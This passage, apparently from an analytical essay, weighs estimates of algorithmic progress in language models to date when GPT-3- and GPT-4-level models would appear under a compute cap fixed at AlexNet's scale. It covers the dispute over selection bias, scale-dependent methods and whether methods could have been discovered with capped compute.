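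A low share for algorithms can also mean that compute grew very quickly. Ho's team think this is the most likely reason the share shrank after 2018, since they saw no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. The date of a GPT-4-level model under a cap depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, not on its share. The shares are also based on the methods researchers actually used, so we can't infer from them whether researchers with less compute would have found the same methods, or whether those methods would have worked as well in smaller runs.

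### Whitfill's objection

The fitted equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Parker Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that this is clearly false and that the resulting error can be large. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, both advantages lower their losses, but the fit accounts for differences in data and not in methods. It therefore attributes too much of the improvement to data and too little to the passage of time, and software progress would then be faster than estimated. Whitfill explains that the bias could also go the other way, because a developer with much better methods may already be winning and see no need for a huge run. If that is typical, the estimate is too high.

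Whitfill ran simulations in which data efficiency truly improved by 45% a year, using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between the amount of data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much methods are assumed to vary between developers, and Whitfill advises against taking the exact values too seriously.

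Whitfill also gives evidence that the estimate is too high. The exponent β in the scaling law describes how quickly the loss falls as data grows. It is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but Ho's team got about 0.04. They calculate the pace of progress by dividing a yearly improvement term by β, so an exponent nine times too small makes the pace nine times too fast. Applying that correction to the whole threefold rate would leave a gain of only about 13% a year. A GPT-4-level model would then not arrive until late 2035 if compute growth were capped at one doubling a year from AlexNet onward.

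That seems too pessimistic. By Whitfill's formula, this kind of selection could explain the whole gap only if a developer with ten times as much data typically had methods almost eight times less efficient than its rivals' in the same year, which is hard to believe. Part of the gap may come from Ho's team dropping the floor, E, from most of their equations. Without a floor, a fit tends to produce smaller exponents to account for losses levelling off. If the yearly term shrinks along with the exponent, their ratio hardly changes, and Ho's team reports that including the floor made no practical difference to the halving time. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and accepts that the two exponents could differ for many reasons.

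Replying in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho concedes that the objection is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks the compute needed falls several-fold each year, because estimates made in different ways are all consistent with that pace and individual comparisons between models support it. The agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on published models and Ho co-wrote two of the main ones. Whitfill would prefer experiments in which researchers set the compute and the methods themselves.

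### Newer and faster estimates

Perplexity on Wikipedia is a poor guide to recent models, which developers mostly compare on benchmarks. Any one benchmark is useful for only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. Their equation is

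score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100% and a is a constant for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through others that did. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The researchers used each model's capability score to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given score had fallen. Their main method gives a 6-fold drop per year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. A simple regression gives 20-fold, and directly comparing models of similar capability gives about 10-fold, with individual estimates from 2 to 400. These figures mostly reflect pre-training, but they include some gains from post-training because benchmarks test finished models.

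The fastest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours restricting AI development. The paper uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It draws a line through the models that reached a given capability level with the least compute, and finds that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year. "Catch-up" means reaching a level that another developer has already reached. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, but if everyone's compute were capped at the same level, there would be no much larger model to learn from. The catch-up rate is therefore probably too fast for the capped world.

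Estimates of this kind often depend on a handful of models, and they can be far off. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month of progress would imply an efficiency gain of more than 200 million-fold a year.

Ho's own best guess, which counts all training compute including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He says his guess might change from day to day. He is also unsure how fast progress was before the recent growth in post-training, so the guess suits the years since GPT-4 better than the whole period since 2012. In policy work, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a similarly wide range, 3- to 60-fold, when arguing that a compute limit would have to be lowered over time to keep dangerous models out of reach.

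Some people think even threefold a year is too fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, argues that, apart from the Transformer and getting its basic settings right, improvements to the core learning method have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. The post also disputes a guess by Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, that the pace in 2025 was about fourfold a year, suggesting that he may be counting some gains twice, for example when engineers restore the efficiency that a cluster lost by growing. The author has never trained a language model and raised the estimate from three- to fivefold after readers objected. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, though, because the post treats better data as a separate source of progress, while software progress as defined for the cap includes it.

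### Comparing individual models

The model gpt-oss-20b provides a rough check on these numbers. It beats GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute, so the whole improvement came from better methods and data. To turn this into a yearly rate, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute in OpenAI's earlier models, and estimated how much compute those models would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. By this estimate, the compute needed fell about 2- to 5-fold a year, or roughly 40- to 4,000-fold over the five years or so between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. Even this seemingly clean comparison leaves a hundredfold range. It also depends on a single multiple-choice exam, which developers can train for.

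An informal estimate from around the start of 2024 is closer to what a capped developer would need. By that estimate, OpenAI would then have needed about 170 times less compute to train a GPT-3-level model than the original run used. Nobody trained such a model to check the estimate, which comes from multiplying guessed ranges for separate improvements, such as a better version of the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. GPT-3 was trained about four years earlier, so a 170-fold reduction works out at 3.6-fold a year.

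At that rate, a GPT-3-level run in January 2024 would have needed 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1.6 times what the AlexNet cap would have allowed. The run would have been allowed under the cap that spring, several months earlier than under the threefold assumption. But parts of the estimate are shaky. It includes a guess that OpenAI's unpublished methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of between 1.5 and 13. Without that guess, the total reduction would be closer to 40-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. The evidence for the better Transformer comes from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, and the estimate allows for a smaller gain in larger models.

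Progress is cheaper to test on GPT-2, which hobbyists can now match. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, reports that his nanochat project matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold drop in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a guess at the breakdown: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware and 8-fold from better data. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations. Together, these estimates imply a 40-fold reduction, or 1.7-fold a year, the same pace that Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition.

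### What the pace does to the dates

The table applies a range of these estimates to a scenario in which training compute at most doubles each year, starting from AlexNet. It uses the general rule for the independent case.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Corresponding estimate | GPT-3-level | GPT-4-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | January 2027 | September 2031 |
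| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's 80% interval | March 2026 | September 2030 |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | December 2024 | December 2028 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, main method | August 2023 | May 2027 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | February 2023 | August 2026 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | February 2022 | May 2025 |

If better methods and data cut the compute needed 10-fold a year instead of 2-fold, GPT-4 arrives four years earlier. Raising the rate from 10-fold to 60-fold brings it forward by only another fifteen months, because the delay is already short. Errors in the estimated rate therefore matter most when the rate is low. The 2-to-22-month interval for the time it takes the compute needed to halve would by itself allow any date from May 2025 to November 2032.

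GPT-4's delay depends only on the pace of progress since its release in 2023. The faster estimates cover that period, which is some reason to prefer them to the threefold estimate, which is based on models from 2012 to 2023. But the faster estimates are based on benchmark scores, and they include gains from post-training and from learning from stronger models. The dates for a capped world are meant to show when a model would match GPT-4's loss, and only the threefold estimate, of the main three, is based on loss. It still looks like the best central assumption, although a model that matched GPT-4 only on benchmarks could well have arrived a year or two earlier.

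A faster pace also means that a smaller training run has to match GPT-4. If the compute needed falls 2-fold a year, a developer in September 2030 has to match GPT-4 with about 180 times less compute than OpenAI used. If it falls 10-fold a year, a developer in August 2026 has to do so with about 2,900 times less, or 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is about a fortieth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

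## Would the new methods have worked as well in smaller training runs?

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a developer under the AlexNet cap would match GPT-3 in December 2024 with about 1/140 of the compute OpenAI used. But Ho's team estimated that rate from models that kept getting larger. Some methods help large runs more than small ones, so part of the measured progress may have come from the growth in compute, and a capped developer would have missed that part. In their benchmark study, Ho and colleagues suggest that the compute needed might have fallen faster for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP than for runs of 10²¹ FLOP, but they had too little data to check.

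### Two lines with different slopes

On a graph of loss against training compute, with logarithmic axes and the unavoidable part of the loss subtracted, each method's results fall on a downward-sloping straight line. The horizontal distance between two lines is the compute-equivalent gain. This gain is the same for training runs of every size if the lines are parallel, but grows with the size of the run if the new method's line is steeper.

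In symbols, each line is L − E = A × C^(−a), where E is the floor and a is the steepness. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain for a run of C operations with the new method:

gain = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a_old) × C^(a_new/a_old − 1)

C drops out if the two exponents are equal, but if they differ even slightly, the last factor becomes very large over the many orders of magnitude between a small experiment and GPT-4.

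The main example is the change from LSTMs to Transformers. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual design for language models in the mid-2010s, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. A Transformer lets each token draw directly on other tokens in the passage and can process them all at once. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared the two designs on speech. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but the Transformer improved faster with size (an exponent of 0.197, against 0.167 for the LSTM), so on those trends it would overtake the LSTM as models grew.

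### Taking a Transformer apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tries to explain the estimated 22,000-fold gain in language models by testing methods one at a time. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced a modern component with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the gains were small. Moving the step that rescales signals inside the network to a better position cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) by 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made less than 5% difference.

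The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains between an LSTM and a modern Transformer gives 21.7-fold, but when the team compared the two models directly, the Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient. They attribute the gap to old components working worse in a modern design than in their original one, so putting a single old component into a modern model overstates how much the newer component improved efficiency. Estimates that multiply separate gains, like the informal 170-fold figure for GPT-3, are probably too high for the same reason.

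### How the Transformer's advantage grows

A 7.9-fold gain is far short of 22,000-fold, so the team trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The fitted exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an older-style Transformer without four later improvements, and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Most of the increase therefore came from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer, and the later improvements added little. On these fits, every tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by 2.1 to 2.4.

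The table extends the fitted lines to larger runs. The gains are newly calculated from the paper's rounded coefficients, and only their order of magnitude is reasonably reliable.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Comparable run | Gain over LSTM, older Transformer | Gain over LSTM, modern Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | Small experiment | 14-fold | 15-fold |
| 6 × 10²⁰ | AlexNet cap, start of 2023 | 500-fold | 1,100-fold |
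| 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 | 4,000-fold | 12,000-fold |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 16,000-fold | 63,000-fold |

At the start of 2023, a developer training at the cap would have gained 30 to 60 times less from the Transformer than OpenAI did with GPT-4. The capped developer's gain would still have been 500- to 1,100-fold, which is a little under two thirds of OpenAI's gain on a logarithmic scale.

Gundlach's team combined their results with published estimates for methods they hadn't tested, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023 (6,930-fold in their first version). Scale-dependent gains make up 88% of the total on a log scale, or a factor of about 1,300, which leaves about 2.6-fold for everything else. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same methods would have delivered a gain of about 20-fold. Over eleven years, that averages 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year for the full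 3,360-fold gain.

The 20-fold figure applies to a world in which no training run ever reached AlexNet's size. It is too pessimistic for the AlexNet cap, which would have allowed runs 60,000 times larger than 10¹⁶ FLOP by 2023.

### How far to trust the lines

The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than half of what AlexNet took. The cap for early 2023 allows 3,000 times as much compute as that Transformer used, and GPT-4 used a hundred million times as much. The fits look very good within the range of the experiments, but they can't show whether the lines stay straight outside it.

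Small errors in the slopes therefore change the estimated gain a great deal. When the team varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Scale-dependent methods still accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is more certain than the size of the gain.

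The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach's team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The team tried to make the comparison fair, for example by testing a two-layer LSTM, which did worse, and by switching off a standard safeguard against overfitting that hurt the LSTM at these sizes. But they left out variants developed after 2018, and *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernised LSTM reaches a lower loss than a Transformer with the same compute. The plain LSTM is still a reasonable stand-in for what developers had in 2012, but newer networks that read one token at a time may not share its shallow slope.

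Translation results provide a rough check at larger sizes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses compute figures from the original Transformer paper. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, against 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for the best rival on one language pair, a gain of at least 20-fold. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and performed about as well as a group of models that used 1.2 × 10²¹, a 50-fold gain. Gundlach's lines imply gains of about 90- and 175-fold at those sizes, three to four times as much. The rivals were the best translation systems of their day, not plain LSTMs, so the gain over an LSTM could well have been larger. The comparison supports a large gain already at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it doesn't confirm the exact slope of Gundlach's lines.

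The experiments also leave out better data, post-training and improvements in how developers split text into tokens, so they can't show whether the gains from these depend on scale.

### Dividing compute between size and data

The other strongly scale-dependent gain in the reconstruction comes from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. For ten times the compute, its rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and uses only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each for the same increase. This is known as the Chinchilla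 rule, after the model they trained to demonstrate it. Later work traced the 2020 paper's error to the small size of the test models and to details of how Kaplan's team counted parameters and started each training run.

Gundlach's team used the Chinchilla scaling law, rather than experiments, to calculate how much compute Kaplan's split between model size and data wastes. For a given amount of compute, they calculated the loss under Kaplan's split, then the compute needed to reach the same loss under the Chinchilla rule. By their formula, the two rules are about equally good near 10¹⁹ FLOP. Switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.7 at the cap's limit in early 2023, compared with 11 at GPT-3's size and more than 60 at GPT-4's.

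The larger savings assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, which they didn't. The rule would have given GPT-3 about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the same scaling law, a developer under a compute cap could have matched GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute by balancing parameters and data.

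### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have very many parameters but use only a small fraction of them for any one token. A dense model, the ordinary alternative, uses all its parameters for every token.

Gundlach's team counted this as a constant gain of at most 2-fold, based on earlier comparisons, though they note that newer designs may behave differently. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, argues that this figure is probably too low and that the gain grows with compute. It cites two sets of experiments that both found a rising gain, although one estimates 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰.

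The 7-fold estimate comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grew as a power of compute, and also grew as the model used a smaller share of its experts for each token. To test the estimate, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, which uses 0.85 billion at a time, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

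A gain that grows with compute can still be substantial at the training sizes a cap allows. The mixture-of-experts run took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the AlexNet cap would have permitted from early 2026. The cap would not have permitted the dense model until the end of 2028.

The slope may not actually change. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes cases in which adding experts mainly shifts the line down rather than changing its slope. In those cases, small runs would get the full benefit.

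### Starting from GPT-3 instead of an LSTM

How long a compute cap delays GPT-3 depends on progress after May 2020. A developer trying to match GPT-3 in 2024 would gain nothing further by switching from LSTMs to Transformers, because GPT-3 was already a Transformer.

Progress measured against an LSTM can come from added compute alone. If developers kept training the same Transformer with 4.2 times as much compute each year, roughly the growth rate of frontier models after 2018, its advantage over an LSTM would rise by 60 to 75% a year on Gundlach's lines, with no new invention. Measured against the previous year's Transformer, progress would be zero. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the same objection to the estimate by Ho's team, which includes both the switch to Transformers and years of growing returns from it.

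A more informative test is to combine the savings that were still available after GPT-3. Balancing model size and data cuts the compute needed about 3-fold. The four later improvements to the Transformer together cut it at most 1.33-fold, and GPT-3 already had some of them. Mixture-of-experts models cut it 2-fold on Gundlach's figure and 7-fold on Tian's. Multiplied together, these give an 8- to 28-fold reduction, which may be generous given how much such gains overlap. The independent case requires a 140-fold reduction by December 2024.

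With an 8-fold saving, the AlexNet cap wouldn't permit a GPT-3-level run until January 2029. With a 28-fold saving, the date is April 2027. Even the 20-fold estimate for mixture-of-experts models brings it forward only to October 2025. These dates include savings only from the methods on this short list. They leave out better data, which would make them earlier.

A developer trying to match GPT-4 may have even less to gain. OpenAI hasn't published the model's design, but GPT-4 came out a year after the Chinchilla rule, so it may already have had a better balance of size and data.

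### Evidence from small models

Some measurements suggest that small runs have improved faster than this list implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a small Transformer, so neither the move from LSTMs nor growth in the size of runs can explain the drop.

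A method can shorten training without reducing the number of operations, though. Sanderson's team tested FlashAttention, which arranges a Transformer's calculations to suit the memory of a graphics chip. It cut their larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, but the model needed just as many steps to reach the same loss. Some of the 700-fold drop probably came from improvements of this kind, which don't make the permitted run any more capable.

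*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency by only 7.5-fold. Yet the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold. This is weaker evidence against the idea that progress favours large runs than the 8,000-fold figure suggests, because that figure is the largest drop in the study. It combines shared progress with features of individual models and developers' private techniques, which alone made a difference of up to 61-fold. It also comes from benchmark scores, so, like the catch-up estimates, it may include gains from training on a stronger model's answers.

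Sanderson's team looked for advances that help small and large training runs about equally, which they call compute-independent. They call an advance compute-dependent if most of its benefit comes in large runs. From published results, they classed Transformers (a 20- to 50-fold gain) and mixture-of-experts models (7- to 11-fold) as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances gave much smaller gains. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which encode word order, each gave a gain of about 1.7-fold.

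They then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention, which they had classed as compute-independent, together gave a 3.5-fold gain in the smaller model but only a 1.8-fold gain in the larger one. If that pattern is real, such methods help developers whose compute is capped the most. Two methods classed as compute-dependent were harmful in the smaller model and roughly neutral in the larger one. Those results are hard to interpret, because both methods have listed gains below 1 in the larger model even though they reached a lower loss than the baseline. The experiment covered only two model sizes and a fixed number of training steps, so it is weak evidence either way.

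Sanderson and colleagues conclude that AI would keep improving if computing power stopped growing, which seems right, but the dates depend on how fast. The 700-fold drop probably overstates the pace when measured in operations, and the list of known methods understates it because it leaves out data. The nanochat comparison with GPT-2 implied about 1.7-fold a year. For runs of the size a cap would allow, around twofold a year therefore looks more plausible than the threefold pace in the independent case. At twofold, a GPT-3-level model would arrive in March 2026 and a GPT-4-level model in September 2030.

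### What scale-dependence implies for future progress

Forethought mainly asks whether AI systems could improve AI methods fast enough to cause runaway progress without more computing power. Scale-dependent gains can support either answer. If past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, we would expect future progress at constant compute to be slow too. But if different methods become useful at different scales, smaller runs are a poor guide to larger ones. Researchers with enough compute for runs of 10³² FLOP might find improvements that nobody could have noticed at 10²⁷. The evidence so far comes from two or three large changes, which isn't enough to choose between these views.

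One proposal for an international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research on methods, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Forethought argues that if much of that fall depends on ever larger runs, a fixed limit would stay effective for longer and there would be less need to restrict research. The argument assumes that gains from post-training also depend on scale. Forethought has no conclusive evidence for this but thinks it likely, because training a model on problems with checkable answers works only if the model already solves some of them.

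Cunningham and colleagues suggest that existing methods may favour large runs because researchers developed them while compute was growing quickly, and that a lasting limit on compute could have led to methods better suited to small runs. If so, even a perfect measurement of how today's methods perform in small runs would underestimate what researchers could have achieved under such a limit.

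## Would the new methods have been discovered under a cap?

The independent case assumes that researchers under a cap would have found each method when they actually did. But they found most of these methods through experiments, which used more computing power every year. A cap that reduced the computing power available for experiments could have delayed even methods that work well in small runs, slowing software progress as well as the growth of training runs.

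### The dispute over small experiments

johnswentworth (2023), who writes under that name on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* that better methods were cutting the compute needed faster than developers were adding compute. If so, a limit on training runs restricts the smaller source of progress. A review posted on the same forum under Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* spelled out what this would mean for a pause. Finding better methods takes a lot of compute, the reviewer wrote, but researchers spend it on many small runs. They train small models, see how the results change with size, and extrapolate, so they usually know how a method will perform before anyone pays for a big run. By the reviewer's estimate, even a permanent ban on runs larger than today's would at most double the time to a given level of AI.

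A reader of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* objected that the usual efficiency estimates don't show whether new methods could have been discovered on older hardware. Hernandez and Brown's result, for example, implies that an image-recognition network from 2019 would have worked in 2012, but not that anyone could have found it then. The reader argued that if computing had stopped getting cheaper, researchers would have spent their time on hand-made tweaks with no lasting value. They would have skipped the trial and error that published papers leave out, or tested good ideas at too small a scale for anyone to notice.

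The reader imagines that computers had stopped improving around 2011, with graphics cards that had 3 gigabytes of memory. If methods improved regardless of hardware, researchers would eventually have built AlphaGo and GPT-4 on those cards, which the reader finds absurd. The history of deep learning seems to support the reader, because if small experiments were enough, the field should have taken off long before graduate students could afford fast graphics chips. In the exchange under Epoch AI's post, a commenter added that networks with shortcut connections, which let signals skip layers, had precursors in 1989, when nobody had the computing power to use them.

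I find the objection convincing against a freeze on all hardware, but a run cap is a much milder restriction.

Under a cap on individual training runs, chips would have kept getting cheaper, and researchers could have run as many experiments below the cap as they could afford. Someone in the thread made this point about the restrictions on graphics chips then under discussion. Another reader asked about a tax that cancels every gain in hardware performance. The reply was that such a tax would slow small experiments too, but that few proposals look like it. Whether the new methods would have been discovered under a run cap therefore depends on how small a useful experiment can be.

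### What 36 methods cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training methods that went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each method, Barnett added up the compute for every model trained in the original paper, including tests of variants. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips, since some methods need a large cluster only briefly.

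Nine of the 36 methods took a negligible amount of compute. For the rest, the amount grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold. Computation per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as buying better chips. The compute used in experiments grew more slowly than that used in the largest training runs, but faster than one doubling a year. Researchers tend to use the hardware they have, so this growth doesn't prove that new methods needed ever more compute.

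Barnett then counted how many methods would have fitted under a fixed cap. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, as estimated by Epoch AI, would have allowed about half, and so would a cap of eight H100s, Nvidia's successor to the A100. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of methods dramatically.

The published figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier work a paper builds on, and later tests that confirm a method in large models. One reader in the LessWrong thread recalled that DeepMind tried about 17 configurations before AlphaGo worked. A discovery could easily have taken several times the compute its paper reports. But researchers with less compute could have tested smaller models and stopped unpromising runs sooner, so they might have needed less than the published figure.

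Neither error changes the count very much, because the compute used for the methods spans five orders of magnitude. By Barnett's figures, a limit of 10²¹ FLOP on each project would have allowed 18 of the 36 methods. It would have allowed 14 if the true figures were ten times higher, and 24 if researchers could have managed with a tenth of the compute.

The result depends more on which methods are counted. Thirteen of them do mathematically equivalent calculations in a way that suits the hardware better. They save time or memory but mostly don't reduce the number of operations, so they add little to software progress as defined for the cap. Seven of the nine methods that needed negligible compute help developers spread training over many chips, which is of little use when eight chips can finish the largest run allowed. Of the 23 methods left after excluding those thirteen, a limit of 10²¹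 FLOP would have allowed only seven.

The hardware result is also less solid than it looks, because Barnett found chip speeds for only 23 of the methods, and 13 or 14 of those fit within eight H100s. Ten of the 13 methods without a known chip speed used more than 10²² FLOP, which would take eight H100s at least six weeks at realistic speed, so their developers probably had more chips than that.

### The same methods under the AlexNet cap

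In 2017, a fixed limit at GPT-2's level would have allowed far more compute than the AlexNet cap. The table compares some of Barnett's totals with the AlexNet cap in the month each method appeared. Byte-pair encoding splits text into word fragments, AdamW is an optimiser, and DeepSeekMoE is a mixture-of-experts design.

| Method | Date | Compute for the whole project (FLOP) | AlexNet cap (FLOP) | Project relative to cap |
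|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | August 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 times |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 times |
| AdamW | November 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 times |
| Rotary embeddings | February 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.6 times |
| Chinchilla rule | March 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 310 times |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 times |
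| DeepSeekMoE | January 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 100 times |

Of the 36 projects on the full list, 12 fit under the cap at the time. Eight more exceeded it by less than a factor of four, which is two years of permitted growth, and 15 exceeded it by more than a factor of ten. A run cap would have been looser, because it applies to each run separately and not to the project's total.

For the Transformer, it matters a great deal whether the cap applies to each training run or to the whole project. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips, which could have done all the experiments in the paper in a little over two weeks at a third of its peak speed. If the cap had covered the whole project, they would have had to wait until February 2019 or do fewer tests. The smaller of their two main models, at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, was well below a cap on each run. OpenAI's estimate of 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP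 puts the larger model below that cap too, but the inventors' own figure of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ puts it above the cap until May 2018. Since the smaller model beat the best rival on one language pair, a cap on each run would probably not have delayed the discovery by much.

The Chinchilla rule is a worse example for the small-experiment view, although the reviewer on LessWrong cited it as one. The experiments behind it were small only by the standards of 2022, since they took about a third as much compute as GPT-3. Kaplan's team had got the rule wrong partly because their test models were so small, but that mistake would have done little harm to a developer under the cap.

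Small tests can also miss a method's value. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to the Transformer that saves memory when a model generates text. Its benefit did not show in small tests, though a critic replied that anyone could have calculated the benefit for large models from first principles. A run cap removes much of this problem anyway, because researchers could test a method at the largest size anyone was allowed to train. They would have missed only methods that were not yet useful to them.

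DeepSeek offers some evidence of what researchers do when hardware is scarce. US export controls limited its access to the best chips, and its engineers came up with more efficient methods. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million hours on more powerful chips. But by Barnett's figures, three of the methods DeepSeek developed took between 1.2 and 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP each, or about 40 to 55% of GPT-3's training compute. DeepSeek had few chips compared with its American rivals, but they gave it vastly more compute than the AlexNet cap would have allowed for a single run.

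Like Cunningham and colleagues, Barnett thinks a strict cap could shift effort towards methods that suit small models, and adds that these might also be cheaper to develop. Epoch AI's image-recognition study points out that few people have had a reason to make small training runs work really well. The record may therefore make progress look more dependent on compute than it had to be.

### A model in which experiments drive progress

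Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments is the only input that matters for finding new methods. They use a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of current methods, E is the compute spent on experiments, and k, β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

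growth of A = k × E^λ / A^β

More experiments speed up progress, but progress gets harder as methods improve. If experimental compute stayed fixed, A would keep rising and its growth rate would fall towards zero. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at the pace that keeps E^λ / A^β constant. The top and bottom of the fraction must then grow equally fast, so

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

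If training and experimental compute both grew by 2.43 doublings a year, the average for training compute between AlexNet and GPT-4, and efficiency grew threefold a year, or by 1.58 doublings, then λ/β is 0.65. At that ratio, if experimental compute had doubled only once a year, efficiency would have grown by 0.65 doublings a year, or about 1.6-fold instead of threefold.

Software progress wouldn't slow immediately. Whitfill's team estimate that it moves halfway to its new pace within months when compute is growing as fast as it has recently. In their equation, the speed of adjustment is proportional to the growth of experimental compute, so the adjustment would take about 2.4 times as long under the cap. This gradual slowdown would make the dates slightly earlier than an immediate one would.

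The last step links efficiency to what models can do. The team measure capability by time horizon, the length of task (in the time it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that this doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If time horizon depends on effective compute, then

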